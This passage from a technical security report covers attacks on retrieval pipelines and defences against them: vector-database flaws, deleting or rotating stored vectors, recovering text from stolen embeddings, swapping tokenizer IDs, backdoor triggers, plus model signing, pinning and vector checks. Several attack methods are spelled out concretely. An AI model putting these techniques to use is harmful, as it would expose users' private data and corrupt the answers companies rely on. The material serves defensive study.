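| Fixed in the 2.6 series | 2.6.5 | 2.6.10 |

A company that upgraded promptly in November 2025 still had the second flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026) lists every version before 2.5.27 as affected, so a company on the 2.4 series has to move to a newer series to fix it. The workaround for the first flaw doesn't cover the second, because requests sent directly to port 9091 bypass a filter in front of the proxy. Blocking that port to outsiders should stop the second attack.

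Either flaw gives an outsider the highest level of access that Li and colleagues consider for the Black-Hole Attack. With that access, the outsider needs only the database's normal commands to carry out the attack or alter a single vector.

Milvus had released fixes for both flaws by the time these descriptions appeared, but upgrading does not remove vectors that an attacker has already planted. Since the second flaw allowed outsiders to manage credentials, a company that left port 9091 open should also look for accounts it doesn't recognise.

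### Flaws around pgvector

A fault in the software between an application and its database can also expose the stored passages. Many companies label each passage with the people who may read it, such as "all staff" or "managers". The application adds a filter to each search so that the database returns only passages the user may read.

SecureLayer7 (2026), a security company, found that Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications in Java, assembled its search filters unsafely. It inserted values into database queries without neutralising quotation marks, so someone who could choose a value could end the quoted text early and add their own condition. The search would then also return restricted passages, such as those meant for managers. The flaw, CVE-2026-22729, affected applications that used Spring AI with pgvector or Oracle's database. The fault was in Spring AI, and pgvector ran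 the queries correctly.

A related flaw, CVE-2026-22730, affected Spring AI's connection to the MariaDB database. An attacker could manipulate a search filter to reveal restricted passages, or the filter in a delete command to erase the whole vector store.

Both flaws can be exploited only if users can influence the filter. The handbook assistant would be vulnerable if it let employees choose their department from a web form and passed on whatever the browser sent, but probably not if it took the department from the company's login records. SecureLayer7 reported the flaws on 31 December 2025, and Spring AI fixed them in versions 1.0.4 and 1.1.3, released on 17 March 2026.

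Because pgvector runs inside PostgreSQL, a serious flaw in PostgreSQL also puts the vectors at risk. The Hacker News' *Researcher Demonstrates Database RCE Exploits Affecting PostgreSQL, MySQL and Oracle* (2026) reported in November that a researcher had shown ways to run code on several general-purpose databases, including PostgreSQL. It reported no attacks using these methods.

### What an intruder can do

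An intruder with write access can use any of the methods for planting or altering vectors, but deletion is simpler. If the intruder deletes passage A, the rule for employees, from the handbook assistant's database, the search still returns the nearest remaining passages, so passage B, the rule for contractors, moves to the top. A company that checks stored vectors against their passages would find no mismatch, because every remaining vector correctly represents its text. To notice the loss, it would have to compare the list of stored passages with the original documents.

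ChromaToast lets an attacker run code inside the server, which gives them more than write access. The code could change search results as the server returns them, even for only one user or subject, while leaving the stored data untouched. Inspecting the database would then not reveal the attack, just as it would not reveal an embedding service altering a question's vector. Neither Tonglet nor Lammerts tested this, but it follows from the control the flaw provides.

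Both of them pay more attention to theft. Lammerts lists what the Chroma server can typically read:

- all passages and vectors, for every tenant
- keys for embedding services such as OpenAI's or Voyage's
- credentials for the cloud storage that holds the collections

A thief with the storage credentials might be able to keep changing the collections after the company has repaired the server, so the company has to replace its keys as well as its software. A stolen embedding key lets the thief run up charges in the company's name. Theft, as in the LiteLLM incident, is probably a more common motive than changing what an assistant retrieves.

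### Recovering text from stolen vectors

A thief who copies a Chroma collection often gets the text along with the vectors. In other systems, the database holds only vectors and identifiers, and the application fetches the passages from elsewhere. An application may also log the vectors of users' questions. Exposing vectors without their text may still cause harm, even though people cannot read them directly.

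Embedding inversion undermines that assumption. Mu and colleagues define it as reconstructing the original data from embedding vectors and treat it as one of the main threats to retrieval applications.

A vector is large enough to hold the information in a short passage. OpenAI's tokenizer for embedding models has about 100,000 tokens, so identifying one takes about 17 bits, and a 200-token passage takes at most about 3,400 bits. A vector of 3,072 32-bit numbers has 98,304 bits. The model may still not preserve the passage's wording, since it is trained to represent meaning.

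The simplest method is to guess the text and check the guess. Let v be the stolen vector and e(t) the embedding of a guessed text t. The attacker embeds many guesses with the same model and keeps the one that gives the highest value of

cos(e(t), v)

If a guess matches the original text exactly, the cosine similarity between their embeddings is 1, apart from tiny numerical differences. Suppose a company stores one sentence for each employee, in the form "[Name] took [number] days of sick leave", and the thief knows the form and has a list of 300 staff. With 0 to 60 possible days, there are 300 × 61 = 18,300 guesses. Embedding them all would cost about two cents at the price Li and colleagues give for OpenAI's smaller embedding model. The thief could then match each vector to a name and a number of days.

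Guessing the text behind a stolen vector becomes impractical when the text could be worded in many ways. A thief can instead train a second network to turn vectors back into text. The thief can easily produce training data by embedding public texts, and can check whether a reconstruction is close by embedding it and comparing the result with the stolen vector.

Reconstructed text whose embedding closely matches the original's may not have the right words. Embedding models are bad at negation, so a reconstruction could have the right subject but miss a "not". The search method also affects the result. HotFlip produced unreadable text when Pathak and Sharma used it to match a chosen vector.

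Both methods work best if the attacker can use the same embedding model as the victim, which is easy if the model is public or offered as a commercial service. Chroma saves the embedding settings with each collection, so an attacker who copies a collection may also learn the model's name. A private model offers some protection, unless the attacker can also copy it or send texts to it.

Short texts should be easier to recover than long ones, because the same number of dimensions represents fewer words. Heavy quantisation should make recovery harder. At one bit per dimension, a 3,072-dimensional vector has 3,072 bits, slightly fewer than the 3,400 needed to store the example passage at 17 bits per token. This is unlikely to protect the passage completely, because ordinary language is predictable and can be stored in far fewer bits per token. A thief may also need only part of the text, such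 as a patient's name and illness.

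## Why these parts are checked less than application code

Before a change to application code goes live, another developer commonly reviews it and automated tests run on it. Tokenizer files, embedding models and stored vectors rarely get the same treatment. Divyanshu writes that users don't usually verify the tokenizers they download. This is one security researcher's impression, but measurements of related habits mostly support it.

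### Configuration files and lists of numbers

Reviewers read what is in the company's own repository. A downloaded model often appears there as a single line of code containing its name, and that line stays the same when the model's files change.

Some companies keep a copy of tokenizer.json in their repository. NVIDIA's edit would then show up in review as one changed line, with the number for "deny" going from 9772 to 3499. A reviewer would reject the change if they knew that these numbers should stay fixed after training, but might approve it if they thought of the file as settings, because nothing about 3499 looks wrong. If the file was already altered when the company first downloaded it, reviewers have no earlier version to compare it with and would have to find the change in a table with tens of thousands of entries.

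Reviewers can't realistically spot tampering by reading the stored vectors. A handbook of 500 passages, stored as 1,536 numbers each, takes 768,000 numbers, and a turn like the one that moved passage B to the top barely changes any of them.

### What scanners look for

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) compared the defences of five public model hubs as of October 2025. Hugging Face was the only one with documented automatic scanning, which looks for malicious code and leaked passwords. OpenMMLab, a smaller hub, has people review each contribution instead.

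Siddiq and colleagues also ran four model scanners on repositories that contain their own Python code. These scanners mainly examine saved model files, and they reported nothing in the code that would run during loading. General-purpose code analysers reported much more, and one of them, Bandit, flagged 2,824 of 36,697 Hugging Face repositories. However, 78% of Bandit's warnings concerned "assert", a common debugging statement, so the model scanners did not necessarily miss thousands of attacks. Still, tools that do little to check Python files are unlikely to detect a wrong number in a tokenizer's vocabulary.

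Holmes reported in May 2026 that no public scanner checked for altered tokenizers. A simple scanner could detect NVIDIA's edit by checking for words that share an ID number, but it would need the original file to detect that two words' numbers had been swapped.

Safe file formats have a similar limit. SafeTensors holds only weights and a description of their layout, so opening a file cannot run hidden code. But the format does not show whether the weights are the right ones, as Dai and colleagues stress. Divyanshu, by contrast, lists altered weights among the things security checks look for. Both can be right, because a scanner can find an operation added to a model's stored calculation, but a changed weight looks like any other number. Performance tests may not reveal the change either. Dai and colleagues cite PoisonGPT, an altered language model that lost less than 0.1% accuracy on standard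 benchmarks.

Hugging Face marks files "ok" if they pass its scans and gives verified badges to organisations whose identity it has confirmed. Neither means that anybody tested the model's behaviour, though a cautious developer could easily take either as approval of the model.

### Automatic loading and unpinned versions

The common loaders fetch a repository's newest version unless the developer pins a revision (names the exact version to use). *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 open-source applications that use ready-made models and have at least 100 GitHub stars. Only 47 (12%) specified a model version.

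Developers seem to be more careful with ordinary libraries. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version, so the other 50 to 60% specified a version. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough. PyPI counted installations of one library in 2026, while the other figure covers projects in a February 2024 snapshot, many of which process images, not text.

Pinning matters partly because published models change. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) counted 524,419 changes to weight files across 52,227 models. Some of these were probably stages of a first upload, but an application without a pinned revision would also accept later changes.

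Python code that comes with a model is an exception to automatic loading, because a developer normally has to allow it by setting trust_remote_code. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 1.74% of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories. About 13% of those repositories had the tag "feature extraction", which many embedding models use. The 1.74% figure is a poor guide to how often developers enable the option, since a few popular models can account for many downloads. DeepSeek-R1 is one model that ships its own code.

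Even developers who make an explicit decision about this option may misunderstand it. Siddiq and colleagues read about 600 developer discussions of this option and a similar one. Some developers thought that it only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning and believed that setting one also set the other. The researchers searched for discussions of the options, so their sample cannot show how common these mistakes are. The library loads a tokenizer.json file without requiring any such decision.

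### Errors that look ordinary

Retrieval systems often make mistakes even when nobody has attacked them. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, the best of five retrievers ranked a wrong passage first for 23% of questions without added noise. If an employee gets the contractors' leave rule instead of the employees' rule, the obvious explanation is that the model confused two similar passages.

Overall accuracy is a poor alarm for a narrow attack. Suppose an attack spoils one result in 1,000, so the error rate rises from 23.0% to 23.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of δ from an error rate of p, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a company has to grade about

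n ≈ 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

results from before the attack and the same number from after it. Here that is about 2.8 million each. A complaint about one question would be far more useful, because the same question keeps producing the same error. But somebody has to investigate the complaint and not put it down to the model.

The application's logs may not help the investigator. An edit like NVIDIA's can go unnoticed in a log that keeps only text. Logs of the retrieved passages will show that passage B ranked first, but not why, unless they also contain the vectors.

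### What vector databases check

Wanger surveyed seven products for three protections: checking that a stored vector is intact, detecting unusual vectors as they arrive, and recording who produced a vector. None had any of the three. "Partial" in this table means that the feature exists but is off by default.

| Product | Logins and permissions | Encrypted connections | Log of who accessed what | Any of the three protections |
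|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qdrant | Yes | Yes | Partial | No |
| Pinecone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weaviate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Milvus | Yes | Yes | Partial | No |
| Chroma | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| pgvector | From PostgreSQL | From PostgreSQL | From PostgreSQL | No |
| FAISS (a library) | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |

The survey is one author's reading of the vendors' documentation in May 2026, and that author, Wanger, also proposes VectorPin, a product of the kind the survey finds missing. The survey covers only what comes with each database. A company can add its own checks, and Cisco's hub scanner works with four of the seven databases. A "yes" means only that a feature exists. For example, attackers could get around the logins in both Milvus and Chroma.

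According to Wanger, vector databases were first used for recommendations and public search, where the vectors weren't confidential and few people had a reason to tamper with them. He compares them to Amazon's S3 storage, where files were often public by default until enough leaks forced a change. A database also can't check a vector against its text if it never runs the embedding model.

### Who is responsible

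At the company with the handbook assistant, the personnel department might write the handbook, a machine-learning engineer might choose the embedding model, an infrastructure team might run the database, and the security team might scan the servers. They could all do their jobs properly without anyone checking that the vectors match their passages.

There is little direct evidence on how companies divide this work, but *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) gives one indication. It describes a trial at a large multinational software company, where security architects, data scientists, operations staff and AI developers were all needed to work out which facts about a model the company had to record. The company already had two checklists for AI software, one for ethics and one from the legal department.

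There is better evidence on how responsibility is divided between companies. Siddiq and colleagues describe a circle of trust in which users rely on the hub, the hub relies on publishers to behave responsibly, and publishers rely on the hub to check and isolate what they upload. The replies Fogel and colleagues got about altered chat templates are consistent with this, because neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio treated the problem as its own.

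### What inventories record

A company can't check a part it doesn't know it uses. In *Software Dependencies 2.0*, 59% of the projects named their models only in the source code, and only 21% listed all of them in a configuration or documentation file. None of these files gave a model's version.

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is meant to fix this. It is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025), for example, includes fields for the model's owner, licence, number of parameters and software dependencies.

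Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an open-source tool to generate AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool gave the AIBOMs an average completeness score of 54 out of 100.

| Information | Share of AIBOMs that include it |
|---|---|
| Name, type and version | 100% |
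| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Training settings | 25% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

The average makes the AIBOMs look more complete than they are, because every one got full marks for required fields such as a serial number. Even the lowest score was 46.6. Erfan and colleagues measured what publishers disclose, not what companies keep in their own records. A company that wants a fuller inventory has to do much of the work by hand. In the multinational's trial, software could fill in only 40% of the fields for models from other suppliers.

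Even a perfect score would not show that a tokenizer is genuine, because the scoring measures documentation, such as licences, datasets and known limitations. An AIBOM can name the right model and version while the company's server loads an altered file. To detect this, the AIBOM would need to include a hash of each file, and somebody would have to check the file in use against it.

### What security guidance asks for

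OWASP (2026), a community that publishes security guidance for developers, released a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. Prompt injection is still first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and AI systems with too much freedom to act, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Supply-chain risks are fourth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" fell from eighth to ninth, with its scope unchanged.

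In the 2025 edition, that entry recommended that companies control who can retrieve which documents, accept data only from trusted sources, audit the collection for poisoned content and keep tamper-proof logs of retrieval. A company could do all of this without comparing a vector with its text. The 2025 supply-chain entry was more relevant, because it recommended using models from verifiable sources and confirming their integrity with signatures and file hashes. This would catch a swapped tokenizer if the company checked every file in the download and not just the weights.

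OWASP links its list to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The attack techniques in ATLAS include supply-chain compromise and publishing poisoned models, and its countermeasures include verifying model files. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published in April 2024, similarly tells organisations to use signatures and checksums to confirm where each component came from and that it is intact. This advice on files is fairly clear, but the figures on pinning suggest that many developers don't follow it. The advice on vectors is vaguer.

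### Whether low scrutiny is reasonable

Perhaps companies check these parts less because they matter less. Somebody who can edit a tokenizer on a company's server can often edit the application too. Somebody who can write to the database can change the handbook's text or delete passages without any vector geometry. Wanger raises the same objection to his own work, asking why a person who can read the raw vectors would hide data in them instead of just copying the documents. His answer is an insider whose employer scans outgoing documents, which is a real but narrow case.

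Past incidents also support this view. The published attacks on tokenizers, embedding models and stored vectors are nearly all researchers' demonstrations. Real attackers who got code into LiteLLM's gateway could have altered vectors, but they took passwords and keys. A company with one security engineer might reasonably spend that person's time on leaked credentials and prompt injection, which are proven problems. Extra checks can also block useful documents. Pathak and Sharma's filter blocked 86% of the documents that people use most.

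The argument about access doesn't apply to public uploads, because an attacker who publishes a model needs no access to the customer's systems. Embedding models are also a large target. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that text encoders, the type of model that includes most embedding models, account for over 45% of downloads from Hugging Face. The attacker might still prefer to hide ordinary malware in the download, but scanners and SafeTensors are designed to stop that. The better they work, the more attractive it becomes to alter the model without adding code. The attacker still has to persuade people to choose the altered copy, so most of this risk falls on companies that use specialised versions published by strangers.

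ChromaToast and the Milvus flaws also required no prior access, because they let outsiders take control of a database through an open port without a password. But an intruder who gets in this way can steal or delete everything, and checking vectors would prevent neither, so patching the server and closing the port should come first. Vector checks become useful afterwards, when the company has to decide whether it can still trust what is in the database.

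The low number of incidents is weaker evidence than it seems. Invicti says the new OWASP edition drew on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. These databases mostly record flaws in software products, so one company's altered tokenizer would probably never appear there, even if the company found it. Invicti also says that a community vote still largely determines the ranking, with the incidents as a check, so ninth place mostly reflects expert opinion.

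Since nobody knows how likely these attacks are, the cost of each check matters a great deal. A check is worth doing if

p × s × L > c

where p is the yearly chance of an attack, s the share of attacks that the check stops, L the loss from one attack and c the yearly cost of the check. Suppose an attack would cost a company $50,000 and a check stops 90% of them. If the check takes an hour of work a year, at $100, it pays for itself when the chance of an attack is above 0.2%. If it takes $20,000 of staff time, the chance has to be above 44%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a small company could reasonably decline to monitor its vectors around the clock. It would have a much harder time justifying the failure to pin a model's revision, which takes one extra setting in the code.

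## Pinning, signing and testing downloaded files

Pinning a download to a revision protects an application best when the developer names the revision by its commit hash. Each change to a repository creates a commit, a saved version identified by a hash, which is a long number calculated from the contents. The branch name "main" always refers to the latest commit, and whoever controls the repository can move a tag such as "v1.0.0" to another commit. Rule *B615* in Bandit, the code analyser that Siddiq and colleagues ran, therefore accepts only a commit hash and warns about downloads that name a branch, a tag or no revision at all.

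NVIDIA pins models this way in its retrieval software. *Source code for nemo_retriever.utils.hf_model_registry* contains a table that pairs each Hugging Face model with one commit. By default, the program stops with an error if a developer requests a model that isn't in the table, which keeps developers from forgetting to pin new models. A more lenient setting logs a warning and uses the "main" branch.

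A pinned commit still relies on the hub to return the right files. A company can remove that dependence by keeping its own SHA-256 hash of each file and checking downloads against it. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing one digit in tokenizer.json gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. hanouticelina (2025) wrote a command for Hugging Face's software that compares files in the local cache with checksums held by the Hub. This check is weaker because it detects an edit on the company's machine but not a bad file on the Hub.

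Pinning ensures only that the file is the one the developer chose. If that file already assigned "deny" the wrong number, pinning preserves the error. Pinning also blocks fixes, so someone has to review new versions and update the pin.

### Signing the whole package

A hash doesn't show who made a file, which is what a signature adds. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes a signing format for models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one signature covers all of a model's files, including weights, configuration and tokenizer. It also covers the chat template if the template is in the signed folder. The process has four steps:

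1. The publisher's signing tool calculates a hash of every file and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
2. The tool signs the manifest with a private key and saves the signature in a separate file, leaving the model files as they were.
3. If the publisher uses Sigstore, an OpenSSF project for signing software, there is no long-lived key to protect. The publisher logs in, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate tied to that identity, such as an email address. It then records the signing in a public log that people can add to but not edit.
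4. Before loading the model, the user's tool checks the signature, the signer's identity and the log entry. It then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

An attacker who wants to slip the deny/allow edit past this check has several options:

| What the attacker does | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Edits tokenizer.json | Fails, because the file's hash differs from the manifest |
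| Also corrects the hash in the manifest | Fails, because the signature no longer fits the manifest |
| Signs the new manifest under another identity | Fails if the user specified whose signature to expect |
| Signs with the publisher's stolen login | Passes, but leaves an entry in the log |
| Edits the file before the publisher signs it | Passes |

The protection in the third row depends on the user checking who signed the file, because a stranger can easily produce a valid signature. IBM's *Signature verification* therefore tells people who download its Granite models to require a specific IBM email address as the signer. In the fourth row, the log helps only if the publisher reads it. *model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation of the OpenSSF tool, advises signers to monitor the log for entries they didn't make. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* adds that the log can expose an insider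 who signs without permission. That would give some protection against the insider with a signing key whom Feretzakis and Papaspyridis consider, though customers may have loaded the model before anyone notices the entry.

Publishers can use ordinary keys instead, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The user then needs an authentic copy of the publisher's public key or certificate. The instructions in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* have the user download the certificate from the same catalogue service as the model. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, so it is safer to get the certificate once and keep it. NVIDIA also recommends checking the hash of the signing tool itself. People install the tool from PyPI, where packages can be compromised, as happened with LiteLLM.

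A manifest covers only the files it lists, so those files still match if somebody adds a template file to the folder. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the tool has an option to ignore files that are not in the manifest. This option is convenient for folders that collect stray files, but it would let an added template through, and the loader might then use it.

A model's signature also doesn't cover modified versions, such as a volunteer's GGUF conversion or an embedding model that someone has fine-tuned for Korean. The people who make these versions can sign them, but their signatures prove only that the files came from them. The original signature also doesn't cover the vectors that a model produces, which would need their own signatures.

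### Which publishers sign

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its model catalogue, NGC, and it marks them with a "Signed" badge. One example it shows is Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature proves that the copy came from NVIDIA, but a user still has to trust that NVIDIA received the right files from Meta.

IBM signs its Granite models but calls signing an experimental feature that might change in incompatible ways. Google has built a prototype for its Kaggle hub that signs models automatically when their authors upload them, according to OpenSSF. This could help adoption a great deal because authors wouldn't have to learn anything new. However, a signature made at upload can't reveal tampering between training and upload.

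Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) lists no model-signing feature among its updates from 28 May to 30 June, although publishers can add a signature file to their own repositories. An update on 8 June makes stolen accounts less likely by letting automated build systems publish models without storing a Hugging Face access token that could be stolen.

Holmes describes the signing tools as ready for production but says they aren't consistently adopted. The examples are NVIDIA's catalogue, PyPI, Maven Central and Homebrew. The last three distribute ordinary software, so they show that Sigstore works at scale but not that model publishers use it. Signatures protect users only if they are checked, and NVIDIA and IBM don't report how many users check theirs.

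Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone altered public models during the July 2026 breach, but Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the intruders had obtained write permissions. Users had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation to learn whether models had been altered. Signatures made with keys that Hugging Face didn't hold would have let users check the signed models themselves.

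### Checking again at load time

A company might verify a model when it downloads it and then use the saved copy for a year. Anyone who can write to the cache in that time can change how the tokenizer handles "deny" without affecting the result of the original check. NVIDIA also describes an attacker who points the application to a different folder instead of changing the cache. A nightly scan of the original folder would then pass while the application loads files from the other one. NVIDIA therefore recommends verifying files at runtime. Google (2025) recommends checking before any use, including when a hub receives a model and when a company selects it for deployment.

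Attackers can exploit even a short delay between checking a model and loading it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes flaws that the security company Zafran found in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library. The library checked whether a model contained its own code separately from loading that code. In one case, a publisher could change the repository between two requests about 0.3 seconds apart. Hugging Face fixed the flaws on 1 May 2026 by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Pinning a commit should also have prevented the change between requests from having any effect, because both requests would have fetched the same version.

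The safest order is to copy the model to a folder that the application can read but not change, verify that folder and load from it. Holmes mentions an add-on for the container system Kubernetes that blocks a model from starting if verification fails. At one gigabyte per second, hashing the 131-gigabyte signed copy of Llama 3.1 would add a little over two minutes to each start, and hashing a 500-megabyte embedding model would add half a second.

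### Testing what the tokenizer does

Checking a tokenizer file's hash or signature doesn't detect changes to the software that reads the file. Zhong and colleagues changed token IDs by altering that software, so the file's hash would still have matched. A team can detect this kind of change by running fixed text through the loaded tokenizer and checking the token IDs it returns.

The table compares five tests on three ways of making a model receive "allow" when somebody types "deny".

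| Test | "deny" gets the number of "allow" | The two words trade numbers | A normalizer rule changes "deny" to "allow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the vocabulary with the original publisher's | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it, unless the test compares the whole file |
| Look for shared or missing numbers | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Encode a text and decode it again | Catches it if the text contains both words | Misses it | Catches it if the text contains "deny" |
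| Compare token numbers with a stored reference | Catches it if the text contains "deny" | Catches it if the text contains either word | Catches it if the text contains "deny" |
| Count the tokens | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The encode-and-decode test needs to include both "allow" and "deny" because the altered file encodes both as 3499 but can decode 3499 as only one of them. If it decodes 3499 as "deny", a text with only "deny" passes, but a text with "allow" comes back wrong. The attacker can avoid this mismatch by giving "allow" the unused number 9772. The two words have then swapped numbers, and the test can't detect the swap because every word comes back unchanged.

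Some clean tokenizers also fail this test. The bert-base-uncased tokenizer turns "Deny" into "deny", so it is better to compare the decoded text with a trusted copy's output than with the original text.

Counting tokens is still worthwhile because it takes little compute and detects the drift TrendAI measured, in which the count roughly doubled. It misses the deny/allow edits because each replaces one token with another, leaving the count unchanged.

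The stored reference is the best single test in the table, provided the text contains the words an attacker chose. A team can't guess those words, but it can test the whole vocabulary. BERT's has about 30,000 entries, so a program can encode every entry and decode every token ID in seconds. Decoding every ID would also catch the edits that Divyanshu made to the model's output. Testing single entries would still miss a normalizer rule that changes "deny" only in the phrase "deny contractors".

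If a tokenizer was already altered when a team pinned it or made a reference from it, neither check will detect the alteration. For embedding models, though, the team can often find an independent reference. If a stranger's fine-tuned model inherited BERT's tokenizer, the team can compare its vocabulary with the one Google published. Added entries may be legitimate, but a common English word should keep its original token ID. This is one of the few ways to test whether the first version was already altered, and it works only for the tokenizer. Fine-tuning is supposed to change the weights, so a difference there isn't evidence of tampering.

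NVIDIA also recommends that applications log token numbers along with text, so that an investigator can see what the model received.

### Testing retrieval with known questions

A team can also write questions whose correct passages it knows, and run them after every update to the tokenizer, embedding model or database. This will detect many accidents, such as a half-finished change of embedding model.

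How well the test detects the deny/allow edit depends on which text passes through the altered tokenizer and how the question is worded. Suppose the test asks "Do we deny contractors remote access?" and expects the new policy, which begins with "Deny", rather than the old one, which begins with "Allow". If only the question passes through the altered tokenizer, the search returns the old policy and the test fails, revealing the edit. The question has to contain the exact word, because "refuse" and possibly "denies" have different token IDs.

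If the policies and the question all passed through the altered file, the policies can tie. The right one may then come first by luck, and a test that checks only rank will pass. Recording the angular margin between the policies reveals the tie, because the margin falls to zero. A consistent swap also passes the test, but it does little harm to the search.

Teams should therefore run the questions against the live index. A test that builds a new small index each time would use the new tokenizer for both questions and passages, so it could pass even while the live index, with vectors from before the update, returns the opposite policy.

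Known questions are much weaker against a backdoor. If the trigger is "cf" and no test question contains "cf", the altered model behaves almost exactly like a clean one. More questions of the ordinary kind don't help much. When n randomly chosen questions all pass, a team can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about

3/n

With 1,000 questions, the limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. A backdoor triggered by a string nobody types by accident causes no failures on ordinary questions, so it meets any limit. *DisarmRAG* describes an attack that avoids such tests by changing the results for a few chosen questions and almost nothing else.

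A team could search for simple triggers by adding each of the 30,000 vocabulary entries to a question and measuring how far the question's vector turns. With 20 questions, that takes 600,000 embeddings, which is practical for a small model. Trying every ordered pair would take 900 million embeddings for each question. The search would also miss the grammar errors that Long and colleagues used as triggers, and probably *DisarmRAG*, which barely moves the questions' vectors.

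## Checking that stored vectors match their text

Wanger proposes a signing scheme, VectorPin, in which the software that loads documents signs a short record for every vector. The record contains a hash of the passage, a hash of the vector, the name of the embedding model and the time of signing. The company stores the record with the vector, and anyone with the signer's public key can check it.

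The check fails if anybody changes a single bit of the vector. If an attacker turns passage B's vector 6° towards the question, the vector no longer matches its hash, even though statistical detectors would probably miss the change. The text no longer matches its hash if someone edits the passage or moves A's vector and record to B's text. An attacker who writes a new record for an altered vector has to sign it with a key that the checker doesn't recognise. Vectors planted by the Black-Hole Attack would have no valid record, so an application that refuses vectors without one would block them.

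VectorPin reports each kind of failure separately. A changed vector suggests tampering, whereas a text mismatch may only mean that somebody edited the handbook and forgot to embed it again.

Because a record isn't tied to a particular place in the database, an attacker could restore last year's leave rule with its original vector and record, and the check would still pass. Wanger reserves optional fields for the identifiers of the passage and its collection. These stop an attacker from reusing a record elsewhere, but not from restoring an old version under the same identifier.

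The main weakness is the signer. Anyone who steals the key or controls the signing software can sign any vector, including one that never represented its text. An honest company can also sign a wrong vector unknowingly. If a hosted embedding service rotates A's vector before returning it, the company signs the rotated vector and every later check passes. Wanger acknowledges that VectorPin protects vectors only after a trustworthy loading step.

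To check whether a stored vector represents its text, someone has to embed the text again and compare the new vector with the stored one. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis study how well this works when the attacker is the signer.

### Why recomputed vectors differ

Embedding the same text twice with the same model often gives slightly different numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order depends on the processor, the software and the number of texts the model processes together (the batch size).

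| Software and precision | What changed between runs | Largest change in any number |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 32-bit | Batch size | About 0.0000001 |
| PyTorch, 16-bit, on a graphics processor | Batch size | About 0.0001 |
| ONNX Runtime, 32-bit | Intel-type (x86) processor or ARM processor | 0.0000002 |
| ONNX Runtime, dynamic 8-bit | The other texts in the batch | 0.03 |

PyTorch and ONNX Runtime are widely used to run neural networks. Dynamic 8-bit calculation sets its rounding based on the texts in the current batch, so one text can change another's vector. The test model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces vectors of 384 numbers, each typically about 0.05 in size, so a change of 0.03 is large.

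A company could avoid these differences by using identical hardware and software, or a model that calculates only with whole numbers. None of the setups that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured gave identical results under all conditions. A checker therefore usually accepts a stored vector v for a text t if it is close enough to the recomputed vector e(t):

cos(v, e(t)) ≥ τ

The tolerance τ is a number just below 1.

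### The margin law

A checker with tolerance τ accepts any vector within an angle α of the recomputed one, where α = arccos τ. Suppose the right passage is at an angle θ_A from the question and its nearest competitor is at θ_B. The attacker turns the competitor straight towards the question by α, which brings it to θ_B − α. No other vector that passes the check could get closer, because that would require a turn of more than α. The competitor takes first place if

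θ_B − α < θ_A

which is the same as θ_B − θ_A < α. The left side is the angular margin, so the attack works on a question exactly when its margin is smaller than α. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call this the margin law. Over a set of questions,

exposed share = (questions with a margin below arccos τ) / (all questions)

In the handbook example, passage A is at +10° and passage B at −15°, so the margin is 5°.

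| Tolerance τ | Turn allowed | Closest that B can get | First result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.1° | −6.9° | B |
| 0.995 | 5.7° | −9.3° | B |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | −12.4° | A |

A tolerance of 0.99 is loose enough to let the contractors' rule replace the employees' rule. Even 0.999 is too loose if the attacker can alter both vectors. Turning A away by the same 2.56° puts it at 12.56°, just behind B at 12.44°. The published figures assume that the attacker turns only the competitor, so they understate what an attacker who can alter both could do.

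A company can calculate its exposure from its own vectors and a log of real questions, without running the attack. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also simulated the attack on 300 questions and got exactly the predicted results. This mostly confirms that their code is correct, because the simulation performs the same rotation as the formula.

### How small the margins are

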